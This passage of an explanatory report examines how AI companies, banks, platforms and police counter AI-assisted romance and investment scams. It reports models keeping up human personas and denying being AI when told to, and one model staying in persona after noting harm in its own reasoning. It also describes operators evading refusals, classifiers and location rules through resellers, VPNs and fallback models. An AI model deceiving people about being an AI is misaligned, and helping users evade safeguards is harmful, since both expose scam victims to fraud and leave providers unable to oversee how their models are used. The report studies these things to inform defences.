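AI companies can see much of the writing in a hybrid operation but little of the deception, because an affectionate message, for example, is deceptive only if the reader is wrong about who sent it. They also can't monitor models that others run. Monitoring has worked best when it draws on evidence from many exchanges, many accounts or several organisations. Checking single messages and trying to make models admit that they are AI have both worked much less well against romance scams.

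### What reaches the provider

When an operator pastes a chat into a consumer account, the provider gets a lot of evidence. The request may contain the target's latest messages, the persona's biography and instructions about tone, often in the operator's own language. Compounds also use these accounts for paperwork, which can reveal more than the chats. A request to record workers' fines and debts, as in the Poipet case, would be very unusual for a translation agency. But the provider can't see whether the operator edits, sends or discards the reply after copying it, and any video call or payment takes place elsewhere.

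An app that uses the API gives the provider different evidence: the system prompt, as much of each conversation as the app sends, and the volume and timing of requests. The provider doesn't receive the app's advertising or payment screens. This mattered in the dating-app case (GTG-15001) because the system prompt resembled an ordinary companion app's, and the studio falsely advertised the service as fully human. The same conversations could have been harmless in an app whose users knew they were talking to an AI.

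Resellers make it harder for AI companies to see who is doing what, because they can mix many people's requests in one account. In a case about virus research, Anthropic traced one account to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic also found fraudulent resellers who advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent their customers' requests to a different model. It says that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, did the reverse, passing almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. A scammer may therefore be wrong about whose model is writing the messages, and a provider may receive scam chats from people who chose a competitor's model.

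If operators run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer receives nothing at all.

### Refusals and checks on single exchanges

Refusals work best on requests that are plainly harmful. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to citing anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified one document as political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building the platform. Both refusals blocked a particular piece of text but didn't stop the wider operation. The first may still have been important, since a published list of supposed militants could have endangered the people on it.

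The alert from a blocked request can be more valuable than the block itself. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers (software that sorts requests into permitted and forbidden) blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic then investigated the activity around the request and found what its text alone would not have revealed, a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

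Romance scams rarely set off such an alarm. Claude stayed in persona in effectively every dating-app exchange that Anthropic sampled, including the few in which it had identified harm in its reasoning. A stricter classifier would not have solved this, because it would also have had to block legitimate companion apps, which produce the same text.

The model's reasoning might be more useful. A provider could send exchanges for review when the reasoning raises a concern, even if the model still answers. If 1 in 1,000 of the 2.36 million messages had come with such reasoning, the network would have produced about 2,400 warnings in two weeks. The true share is unknown, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its systems used these signals. Legitimate companion apps would trigger some of the same warnings, since their users also disclose illness and distress. A warning could therefore only be a reason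 to look at an account more closely.

### Patterns across accounts

Looking at a whole account helps because operators repeat themselves. The Kenyan and Bangladeshi operators both requested text in fixed-format batches. Anthropic built detectors around habits like these, which it calls behavioural signatures. In a romance scam, the signature might be an account that writes to a dozen people under one invented biography and repeatedly asks for excuses for delayed withdrawals. A novelist might ask for either, but is unlikely to ask for both every day and paste in real people's replies.

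Operators can hide a pattern by spreading it over many accounts. The dating apps sent about 169,000 messages a day. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts the studio used, but with 1,000, each would have sent about 170 a day, which is unremarkable for a small app. The Bangladeshi operator spread roughly 100 batches over 29 accounts, or three to four per account.

Providers can recover the pattern by linking the accounts, comparing how they connect, when they are active and what text they reuse. In the virus-research case, for example, the reseller's logins came through the same proxies (relay computers that hide a user's location) as a network of fake accounts that Anthropic had already banned. In the dating-app case, Anthropic banned a group of throwaway organisations together with accounts that the studio's employees held directly.

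Most of those accounts belonged to Chinese reseller networks, which Anthropic says it often disrupts through its broader work against account abuse, so a company can cut off part of a scam without recognising it as a scam. But linking accounts can produce false connections, because two strangers who use the same VPN or buy from the same reseller may appear to be working together.

### Location, identity and resellers

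Location rules have not kept determined operators out. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but the dating-app studio got in through resellers, and operators at three Iranian propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers. (The Iranians then repeatedly told Claude where they were and whom they worked for, which helped Anthropic identify them.)

However, a location rule gives a company simple grounds for a ban. Two researchers used Claude to study toxins with both medical and military uses, and Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic banned them for evading its regional limits, so it didn't have to prove what they intended. Intent is also hard to prove in a romance scam, so a location rule could help there too, but not against a scam compound in a country where the company offers its services.

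When Anthropic suspects that an account is reselling access or operating from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. This hinders an app studio that needs hundreds of accounts more than a compound where each worker needs only one and has a real identity to show. Attackers can also use someone else's identity. In a hacking case Anthropic describes, they steered victims through a genuine identity check and then took over the verified session.

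OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict resale. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but not for apps that only use a model to power their own features. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids unauthorised resale and proxying. These rules may make legitimate intermediaries take more responsibility for their customers, but they probably won't deter illicit resellers, who already rely on stolen cards and false names.

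Banning their accounts hasn't stopped them for long either. Anthropic found that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used two pools of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the other. That case didn't involve scams, but scammers can rent the same kind of access. Because one reseller network often serves several organisations, closing it can disrupt many abusers at once, but it also cuts off people who use it only because they live in countries where the service isn't available.

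### Services that keep no data

Some business customers have a zero-data-retention arrangement, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's replies. The virus researchers' platform used a service with this arrangement to hide what its users were asking. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with the same arrangement.

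A provider that keeps no data can still filter each request as it passes through, but it can't later compare that request with last month's. The purpose of a romance scam takes weeks to become clear, so the provider loses most of what makes account review effective.

Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a compromise in which Google may log business customers' prompts if automated classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation. This is reasonable for requests that look suspicious on their own. It would have helped little with the dating apps, where no single exchange revealed the fraud, unless the classifiers could recognise a pattern before any logging began. It might be better for providers to offer zero retention only to customers whose business they have checked. Anthropic argues for something similar in biology, where it wants both retained data and evidence about who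 the user is.

### Bans and returning users

A ban interrupts an operation but often doesn't end it. The operator of the virus researchers' platform was back within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to try to return as well, and has set its detectors to flag the same habits. They may catch someone who reuses an old program, but a more careful operator could change the batch size to avoid detection.

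OpenAI says it took steps to make it harder for the Poipet network to regain access, but it doesn't describe them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported whether the scammers it banned in 2026 came back.

The damage from a ban probably depends on how much of the work the model was doing. Compound workers who lose a ChatGPT account can open another, use a translation app or type messages themselves while looking for a replacement. A network of unattended personas that loses its model goes silent in thousands of chats at once, and the studio needs another model that can take over each relationship without the user noticing. Resellers that automatically rotate accounts shorten the interruption, so a ban is likely to do the most damage when app stores and payment companies act at about the same time.

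### Sharing leads

Two of the nine influence investigations that Anthropic published in September 2026 began with outside tips. Anthropic credits the other seven to its own detection or investigations. Tips may matter more for scams. The Poipet investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and an independent researcher had pointed Anthropic to the Telegram bot for romance scams a year earlier.

OpenAI doesn't say what WhatsApp's lead contained, but the two companies had access to complementary evidence. WhatsApp can notice accounts that contact large numbers of strangers, although it can't read their encrypted chats. The scammers asked ChatGPT to translate messages, so OpenAI could read those messages but couldn't see how many people received them. OpenAI later passed further signals to other companies and to the authorities.

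In the Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about a returning offender on OpenAI's platform, and Anthropic found the operator by searching for related activity. The operator may have moved to Claude after being banned from ChatGPT, or may have used both all along. In either case, a ban by only one company would have left the operator able to use the other company's model.

The investigators INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner provided the tip about the Central African Republic. Their reporting prompted Anthropic's review and independently confirmed who was involved, which an AI company can't easily establish from text requests alone.

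AI companies can also share what they find with other companies. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the identities of the dating apps' publishers, and notified the other AI companies whose models the studio was using. Anthropic doesn't say what these companies did with the information. Removing the apps would probably have hurt the studio more than losing Claude, because the studio could have used another model to write the messages but would still have needed a way to reach paying users.

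The main weakness of tips is that somebody has to notice the operation first. Companies also have little reason to publicise tips that led nowhere, so the success rate is unknown. A mistaken tip could get an innocent business banned by several companies at once, so each has good reason to check the evidence itself.

### Do models admit to being AI?

Another approach is to make the model tell the target that it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues told three models to keep up a human persona, and none admitted to being an AI in 100 answers each. A true disclosure rate of up to about 3% per model could have produced the same result by chance, but a rate that low would make little practical difference. The researchers reported the finding to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in August 2025.

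The UK's AI Security Institute has since tested more models. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) put 20 versions of the question to six text models under various system prompts. The institute's later benchmark, *RealityTest* (2026), used questions that people in 49 countries wrote or spoke when asked how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI. It compared 17 text models and 6 speech models, then tested the best three of each type under more pressure. The table gives the share of answers in which the model clearly said it was an AI.

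| Test | No role | Playing a role | Told to hide being an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gressel and colleagues, three models | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |
| Gausen and colleagues, six text models | Nearly 100% for most | Under 50% for most | Below 1.5% |
| *RealityTest*, six best models | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |

Newer models did better in some conditions. When playing a role with no instruction to hide anything, GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI in 13% of answers and GPT-5.1 in 86%. But Claude Opus 4.6, which disclosed this nearly 90% of the time with no role, fell below 5% when given a one-sentence instruction to hide it. A scammer would naturally include such an instruction, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. The companies have since released newer models, whose rates could be higher or lower.

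Some personas make models less likely to disclose that they are AI, even when they haven't been told to hide it. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked sixteen open-weight models about their knowledge and expertise. The models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of answers under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2% when playing a professional. This suggests that a model playing an investment expert could describe years of experience without being told to lie. The result doesn't show that the models would lie if asked directly whether they were AI, because the study's questions didn't ask that.

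People also don't always ask directly whether they are talking to an AI. In *RealityTest*, only 31% of the responses did, even though the researchers had told participants to find out. Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because people didn't want to offend a real match. Requests such as a video call were more common there, and the dating-app studio hired gig workers for requests like these.

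Better disclosure could still make a large difference to unattended personas. Suppose each of the 25,000 dating-app users had tried once to find out, and 31% had asked directly. About 390 of them would have learned the truth from a model that disclosed 5% of the time, compared with about 7,000 at a 90% disclosure rate. The real numbers would have been lower, since many users probably never tried.

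Reaching 90% disclosure will take more than an extra instruction. When Gausen and colleagues added "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to system prompts that also told the models to hide it, the models still disclosed less than 25% of the time. They recommend training models to treat disclosure as a fixed rule that developers can't override, while leaving names, styles and roles adjustable. A companion chatbot could then stay in character until the user directly asked whether it was an AI.

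### Company rules and disclosure laws

All three companies forbid the frauds described here, but their rules on disclosing the use of AI differ. Anthropic bans bots that claim to be human and requires consumer chatbots to identify themselves as AI, either at the start of each session or in the product's interface. OpenAI bans deceit, fraud, scams and impersonation, but its usage policies contain no general requirement that chatbots identify themselves as AI. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bans scams. It also bans trying to deceive people by claiming that a person alone created generated content.

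These rules apply to customers and don't guarantee how a model behaves. Anthropic forbids its customers to pass Claude off as a person, but Opus 4.6 nearly always posed as one when instructed to. The rules are therefore most useful as grounds for a ban once the company has found the operation.

Laws have a similar limit. Gausen and colleagues cite the EU AI Act and California's BOT Act, in effect since July 2019, as laws that require disclosure but give little guidance on what reliable disclosure would look like in a live conversation. *RealityTest* says the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU Act start on 2 August 2026. That date alone doesn't establish which duties now apply in practice or whether anyone is enforcing them.

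Disclosure laws are likely to matter most to companies with a product, a bank account and something to lose. A regulator could plausibly target a dating-app publisher, and might find a missing label easier to prove than intent to defraud. The operators of a scam compound are already committing much more serious crimes and have little reason to worry about a labelling offence.

### When a person relays the answer

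Even a model that always answered truthfully about being an AI would not expose most hybrid operations, because a person controls what the target sees. When a target asks a compound worker "are you a bot?", the worker can type "no" without consulting the model. If the worker pastes the question into ChatGPT and it replies that it is an AI, the worker can delete the reply before the target sees it and write another.

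The denial may be true, since a person is holding the phone. A duty to tell people that they are "interacting with an AI system" is hard to apply here, because the target is corresponding with a human who gets AI help with the wording. If the duty were extended to all AI-assisted writing, it would cover millions of honest people who use a model to translate or polish their messages, and scammers would ignore it.

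Disclosure therefore helps mainly where nobody reads the message before it goes out, as with the dating-app personas and the "Date Bait" receptionist. If models disclosed reliably, such operations would have to hire people to watch the chats, add software that blocks the admission, or switch to a model that still lies. Hiring people would bring back some of the labour cost that automation removed, but the other two options are cheaper, which limits how much this defence can achieve.

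### Privacy, false accusations and displacement

Account review means that a company's software, and sometimes its staff, reads private conversations, including the words of targets who never agreed to the provider's terms. If scammers are rare, many of the conversations that staff read will belong to innocent people. Providers can reduce the intrusion by starting with automated checks and account data, and by letting staff read only what they need to decide a case. Account data can still mislead, because a person who uses a VPN to avoid state surveillance may look much like an operator hiding in a compound. These problems are a better argument for short retention periods and restricted access than for having no review.

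Companion apps and translators are at particular risk of being banned by mistake because their requests can look just like a scammer's. The best safeguard is for providers to check evidence outside the chat before banning anyone. A provider could ask a developer which product a system prompt belongs to, then install the product and see whether it tells users they are talking to an AI. An honest companion app should pass this check easily.

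OpenAI once did something closer to this. According to its policy's change log, it required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring their use. A review would not catch everyone, because the dating apps had features that changed their behaviour during Apple's and Google's checks. A customer who comes through a reseller may have no product to show, though that would justify a closer look. Some mistakes will remain, and a wrongful ban could close a small business. OpenAI allows appeals but doesn't state in its policy how many succeed.

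Good evidence supports the objection that banned operators will just use another model. After ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Chinese operators apparently ran it anyway. The developers of the virus researchers' platform automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A pre-release test failed if any of those requests still reached Claude.

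Switching can still be a setback. In another biology case, Anthropic's classifiers kept a bird-flu researcher on its weakest models, which could offer only limited help. A weaker model is less of a setback for fraud, because translation and friendly conversation don't require the best one. But switching could be hard for operators with few technical skills. The staff of "Date Bait" needed ChatGPT's help just to connect their software to OpenAI's API, so running a model on their own machines might have been too difficult for them.

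Monitoring can produce useful evidence even when it fails to stop an operation. The Chinese user came back to ChatGPT to edit status reports, and OpenAI learned about the wider programme from those reports. It would not have seen them if the user had moved all the work to a private model. Displacement is a strong reason not to rely on AI companies alone, but a weaker reason for them to stop monitoring.

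### How much misuse goes unseen?

Published ban counts don't show which monitoring policies work. A company that bans more accounts this year may have faced more scammers, searched harder or counted differently. The reports also leave out how many suspicious accounts the company cleared, how many it banned by mistake and how long the rest had been running before they were banned. For example, Anthropic's figures for the dating apps cover two weeks in April 2026, but the company doesn't say when the studio started using Claude.

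Companies could estimate the hidden part by comparing two ways of finding scams. If their own monitoring finds *a* operations, outside tips identify *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total number is roughly:

N ≈ a × b / m

AI companies can estimate how many operations they miss by comparing those found through monitoring with those identified by tips. Suppose monitoring finds 200 operations and tips identify 50, of which monitoring had already found 10. Monitoring has then caught a fifth of the operations known from tips. If it catches the same share of all operations, there are about 1,000, including about 760 that neither monitoring nor tips found. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the two searches are independent, which is doubtful here because careless scammers are easier to find by either route. The real total would then be higher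 than the estimate.

A systematic search would also help, because it shows much more about how common a problem is than five striking cases do. For example, Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 distinct biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a similar search for false romantic personas.

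Outsiders could test the monitoring by running harmless imitation scams on volunteers and timing how long the accounts last. OpenAI's policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so researchers would need its permission. Even a perfect audit of one company would miss operators who use a competitor's model or run an open-weight model themselves. Providers could be catching most AI-assisted fraud or very little of it, and it isn't possible to tell which from the public evidence.

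## Which defences work whoever writes the messages?

A scam needs accounts, a way to reach the target and a way to collect money, whether a person or a model writes the messages. Defences aimed at these needs don't have to recognise AI, so better models shouldn't make them obsolete. The best results so far come from controls on phone calls in Singapore and a British rule that makes banks refund victims. It is much less clear that either has reduced long investment scams, and some fraud seems to have moved to routes the controls don't cover.

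### Phone lines, sender names and platforms

Scam cases in Singapore fell by 14% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) shows how scammers first made contact:

| First contact | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 3,206 | 1,631 | −49% |
| Social media | 5,883 | 4,488 | −24% |
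| Messaging platforms | 4,731 | 4,636 | −2% |
| Online shopping platforms | 1,857 | 1,890 | +2% |
| All scam cases | 19,644 | 16,821 | −14% |

The drop in phone scams equals more than half of the overall fall. Singapore's telecom companies blocked more than 70 million potential scam calls in six months. They also let subscribers block all calls from abroad, and over 1.3 million have done so. To call these subscribers, a scammer abroad needs a local line, and police can look for whoever registered it. In February 2026, the regulator also capped postpaid SIM cards at 10 per subscriber. Several of these measures overlapped, so the figures can't show which helped most.

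Singapore's government agencies also send nearly all their texts under one name, "gov.sg". The police report no scam texts among 360 million messages under that name. This protects the name, but scammers can use others. Police describe fake courier messages that arrive through Apple's iMessage from random email addresses.

Phone controls probably do less against romance-baiting, which rarely begins with a call. Removal of accounts and adverts by platforms matters more for these scams. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police disrupted 37,500 WhatsApp lines, 31,600 online accounts and adverts, and 52,200 websites. These totals, like AI companies' ban counts, measure effort better than results.

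The 36% fall in cases that began on Facebook is more encouraging. The police partly credit government orders to Apple, Google and Meta about impersonation scams. Stricter codes of practice, which require platforms to check that anyone advertising financial services has a licence, followed only in August 2026, so they can't explain the fall. Sharing information may help too. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, describes a test in which shared intelligence helped a major platform detect 30% more fraudulent adverts.

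Removal from app stores matters less to a fake investment platform than to a business like the dating apps, because the platform can keep operating as a website. Singapore's police say that some victims downloaded fake investment apps from official stores, so the stores' vetting misses some. Nobody seems to have measured how much money app removals save.

### Are losses really falling?

The Singapore Police Force put losses at S$410.6 million for the first half of 2026, down 17.9% from S$500.2 million a year earlier. But its *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) originally gave S$456.4 million for the earlier period. The fall between the two first-published figures is only 10%.

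The revision a year before was much bigger. Police first reported losses of S$385.6 million for early 2024, then reclassified cases and raised the figure to S$522.4 million, according to The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025). Another revision that large seems unlikely, but it would turn the 2026 fall into a rise of about 11%. The fall in cases is safer evidence than the fall in losses, because the case count for early 2025 changed only from 19,665 to 19,644.

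Singapore's investment scams, the category closest to romance-baiting, declined less than most other types of scam. Cases fell by 16% but losses by only 5%, so the average loss per case rose from about S$66,500 to S$75,300.

### Checks and delays when someone pays

About 81% of reported scams in Singapore involved transfers that the victims made themselves. In these cases the account holder is the one logging in, so stronger passwords don't help and the bank has to make the customer reconsider the transfer.

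A payee check compares the name that a customer types with the name on the receiving account. It works best when a scammer poses as a known supplier and gives new bank details. British cases of this kind fell from 4,721 in 2020 to 2,305 in 2025, while the largest banks were using such checks, though other measures may have contributed. The check is less useful in a romance-baiting scam, because the scammer can give the account holder's real name and invent a reason why the account is in that name.

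Delays give the customer time to think and the bank time to investigate. Singapore's major banks have added waiting periods before customers can raise their transfer limits, and since October 2025 have held or blocked payments that would drain accounts with large balances. One British payment firm introduced holds together with new detection software and warnings, and reported losses about 50% below its forecast. This is weak evidence, because the forecast may have been too high.

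Warnings seem to work best when they can state a simple rule, for example that banks never ask customers to move money to a "safe account". British losses to scammers posing as police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025. UK Finance thinks public campaigns and warnings during payments probably explain the fall. A simple rule is harder to write for investment advice from someone the customer loves.

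Banks get several chances to intervene. The average British romance scam in 2025 involved 9.7 payments of roughly £640 each, so a bank that acts on the third payment can still prevent most of the loss. Branch staff who suspected a scam called the police 12,034 times in 2025, which UK Finance says prevented £58.8 million in losses, or about £4,900 per call. But branches handled only 6% of the money lost to bank-transfer scams, while more than half went through mobile banking.

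### Telling people they are being defrauded

Police and banks can also contact likely victims first. In three operations in the first half of 2026, Singapore's police and partner banks sent texts to more than 9,180 people. The police say this averted over S$99.5 million in losses, about S$10,800 per person. The saving is an estimate of what people would otherwise have paid, and the police don't compare recipients with similar people who received no text.

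A warning of this kind comes from outside the conversation, so it doesn't matter how well a model writes. The target may still trust the persona more than the warning, and a closer can tell them to expect interference from the bank. Staff at British payment firms call overcoming this trust "breaking the spell", and many firms now have specialist teams for it.

If this fails, police in Singapore can order banks to restrict the accounts of victims who still believe the scammer. They gained this power in July 2025 and had issued only 18 orders by the end of June 2026. That restraint is reasonable, since an order takes away an adult's control over their own money, but it means the measure has protected very few people.

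### Making banks pay

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of domestic bank-transfer scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The receiving firm holds the account the scammer uses, and previously had little financial reason to look for it.

Two official-looking sets of figures seem to disagree about the results. UK Finance reports that losses rose in 2025:

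| Type of scam | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | £158.1m | £221.5m | +40% |
| Purchase | £98.7m | £118.1m | +20% |
| Advance fee | £35.3m | £58.4m | +65% |
| Police or bank impersonation | £67.9m | £55.5m | −18% |
| Romance | £31.8m | £39.2m | +23% |
| All bank-transfer scams | £484.0m | £576.4m | +19% |

However, Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, found that losses were about 21% lower after the rule took effect than in 2023, a saving of £73 million a year.

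Much of the difference arises because UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the payment took place. Victims may take 18 months on average to report an investment scam, so many of the 2025 claims probably concern payments from before the rule. Investment scams account for about two thirds of the rise in the table. The delay explains less of the rise in purchase and advance-fee scams, which victims usually notice sooner.

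The same delay limits what can be concluded from Frontier Economics' 21% figure. To make a fair comparison, Frontier counted only losses that victims reported within six months, which leaves out many of the longest scams. The figure is therefore evidence about quicker frauds, and it is too early to tell how the rule has affected romance-baiting.

The best evidence that the rule itself mattered is that rates of incoming fraud fell most at the firms where they had been highest. They fell by 52% to 94% at the five firms with the highest rates, and by 23% at most at the five with the lowest. Firms with the most to lose under the new rule should have acted most, and many said in interviews that they had. But unusually high rates also tend to fall back towards the average anyway. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the fall it caused.

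Scammers may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. It excludes payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers between a customer's own accounts, which is a serious gap in protection against fake crypto investments. Estimated losses through exchanges rose from £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, although they were already growing before the rule. Losses on international transfers rose by £39 million, about half the amount saved on domestic payments.

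Refunds don't take the money back from scammers, either. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims. The main hope for the rule is that banks will block more payments to avoid paying refunds. So far, the rule doesn't seem to have made customers careless, perhaps because only 24% of those surveyed in January 2025 knew about it. But Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports that refunds reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest since the rule began. This could mean late claims are arriving or fraud is growing again.

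UK Finance argues that technology and telecom companies should pay too, because 66% of cases begin online and 17% by phone or text. Banks would benefit from sharing the bill, but a bank can usually act only at the last step, while a platform could stop the first message.

Australia has chosen this broader approach. In *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026), the Australian Treasury announced that banks, telecom companies and major digital platforms would have legal duties to fight scams. Most of these duties start on 31 March 2027, according to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page from ASIC, the financial regulator. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says companies could face penalties of up to A$50 million per breach and lawsuits from victims. Under draft rules, victims would also automatically get refunds for verified losses below A$3,000, which would help with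 many small purchase scams but hardly at all with the loss of a pension.

Australian losses rose 7.8% to A$2.18 billion in 2025 while reports fell 2.7%, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams*. In *Wrong direction*, the Consumer Action Law Centre blames the government for leaving a law from February 2025 unused. But losses didn't rise in every category. Investment losses fell from A$945 million in 2024 to A$837.7 million, according to Insurance Business' *Australia records over $2 billion in annual scam losses*, and romance losses also fell by about 11%. Losses outside the five largest categories rose by roughly half, which might reflect new kinds of scam or changes in how agencies classify reports. In either case, the 2025 figures can't show whether the law's duties work, because those duties have yet to start.

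### Freezing the money

A freeze works only if it happens before the launderers move the money on. Singapore's police froze S$97.7 million in scam proceeds in the first half of 2026, equal to about 24% of reported losses. They call this money "recovered", but they may not have returned it to victims.

Freezing worked less well for cryptocurrency. The police froze about S$8 million of it, or 12% of reported cryptocurrency losses, compared with about 26% for other money. This could improve, because Tether and USD Coin made up roughly 80% of those losses, and the companies that issue these coins can freeze them at a given address. Nobody can do that with bitcoin unless it reaches an exchange or another company that will cooperate.

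Reported cryptocurrency losses in Singapore fell by 43%. This may overstate the improvement, because the police count only coins that left a victim's own account or wallet, not bank transfers to fake crypto platforms.

Banks can also use a known scam account to find others. In a Singapore trial, police gave selected banks the details of accounts linked to scams, and for each one the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. This defence targets accounts, so it doesn't depend on whether a person or AI writes the messages, though scammers can recruit new account holders.

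Some scammers avoid banks. Police in Singapore describe victims handing over cash, gold and luxury watches in person. This gets round payment delays and account freezes, but the gang needs a courier in Singapore, whom local police can arrest.

### Chatbots that pose as victims

Defenders can use a language model to play the target and collect the scammers' payment details. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system built at UC San Diego to do this. The researchers invented 37 people, gave them life stories and AI-generated selfies, and opened accounts for them on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky. The accounts liked and reposted popular content but never wrote to anyone first. When a stranger made contact, a person checked that the approach looked like a scam before a model took over most of the writing.

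The model played someone who wanted to make money but was bad with technology. If the scammer suggested moving to another app, the model asked which apps they used, exposing more of their accounts, and then insisted on WhatsApp. If the scammer asked for money, the model asked for the exact payment details and then invented a problem, such as a forgotten password, so that the scammer would offer another payment method. People approved selfies and moves between apps.

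In seven weeks of 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact and Chatterbox talked to 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest lasted 46 days. Links appeared in 9.4% of conversations, CashApp accounts in 3.7% and cryptocurrency addresses in 2.9%. The paper's breakdown by platform covers 765 conversations, so only about 22 produced a cryptocurrency address. Those addresses typically came after more than 70 messages.

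Each address could still be useful if an exchange or a bank acted on it before a real victim paid. Spokoyny and colleagues suggest this use but haven't tested whether it reduces losses. Platforms may be able to use their data sooner. Half of the scammer accounts were less than about 60 days old, so a platform could limit how many strangers a new account can contact. That limit wouldn't affect older accounts, and a tenth of the scammer accounts were more than two years old.

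Chatterbox is less promising as a way to waste scammers' time. Scammers sent it about 21,000 messages, which one worker sending 720 a day could write in 29 days. A hundred times as many messages would occupy only about 60 workers over the seven weeks, and those workers would probably be low-paid chat staff rather than closers.

A newer project with a very similar method, presented in Las Vegas in August 2026 by BeeSafe AI co-founder Ariana Mirian, has tracked over 1,000 conversations. According to SC Media's *Talk to the LLM*, about two thirds of scammers wanted to change platforms after some 25 exchanges, and the request for money came after about 60. Mirian said the scammers were still mostly human and used surprisingly little AI.

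This seems to conflict with the interviews, in which every insider reported using ChatGPT daily. Most likely, the project could detect fake media or superhuman speed but not a worker who pastes in a polished translation. Chatterbox found only a few traces of AI use, including four AI-generated clips of Elon Musk's voice and a message containing "please improve this sentence", apparently meant for a model. Scammers on these social networks may also work differently from those in the compounds, since some used a codeword associated with Nigerian scammers.

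If scammers automate the chat, a system like Chatterbox will no longer waste their time. It could still collect payment details, because an automated scam has to tell the victim where to send the money.

### Raids, sanctions and rescues

Police action since 2025 has freed workers and closed sites, but syndicates have rebuilt quickly. Militias on Myanmar's border with Thailand released about 7,000 workers in early 2025, but new compounds went up in Myanmar after a further crackdown that autumn. Freeing people who are being beaten and held captive is worth doing even if it doesn't reduce fraud, but it leaves the syndicates with their managers, money and customer lists.

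Action against owners and suppliers could do more lasting damage. In October 2025, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Chen Zhi, the alleged head of a large scam business in Cambodia, and Cambodia later extradited him to China. Sanctions freeze assets and stop banks from dealing with the people named, so they hurt owners with property and companies abroad. They matter less to a small gang that rents a few rooms and keeps its money in cryptocurrency.

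Scammers' suppliers also faced disruption in late 2025. Di Girolamo reports that the software seller 007TG closed in the same month that trading effectively stopped on the public Telegram groups of Tudou Guarantee, a marketplace strongly associated with scams. It is unclear whether police pressure caused either event, and sellers can reopen under new names.

International operations have frozen many accounts but little money in each. In the first half of 2026, police from ten Asian and North American jurisdictions, including Singapore, arrested 3,000 people and seized about S$207 million from more than 101,000 bank accounts. That is roughly S$2,000 per account, which suggests scammers spread their money widely or had already moved most of it.

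Raids could also speed up automation by making human labour more expensive. Suppose police close a 300-person site every two years, and each closure costs the syndicate $1 million for a new site and $1 million in lost income. This adds about $9 a day per person to the $10 assumed earlier for a captive worker. The total, $19, is close to the $22 a day for a fairly expensive model at 2023 prices, and well above the $2.90 for a cheap one. These costs are invented, but they show how frequent raids could make automation cheaper than captive labour.

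Judging by the new compounds, syndicates seem to have responded so far mostly by moving people. The risk of automation is a poor reason to leave captive workers where they are, but it is a good reason to go after closers, launderers and account suppliers as well as buildings, because models can't easily replace these people.

### What people and firms can do

The most dependable habit is to check a claim through a channel that the other party didn't supply. The consumer group Which? advises people to contact the person or organisation directly, using trusted contact details. Someone who gets a call from their "bank" should hang up and ring the number on their card. This works however convincing the caller sounds, because the scammer doesn't control the bank's real number. Several Singapore banks now make this easier by showing a notification in their app when they really are calling.

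Checking is harder with a romantic persona, because there may be no one else who knows the person. The target can still check parts of the story by calling the supposed employer's switchboard or looking up the investment firm in the financial regulator's register. A video call or a small successful withdrawal is poor evidence, since scammers routinely provide both. Telling a friend before sending money may help more, because the friend isn't attached to the persona. Singapore's pension system formalises this by letting members name up to two people to receive copies of alerts about important transactions.

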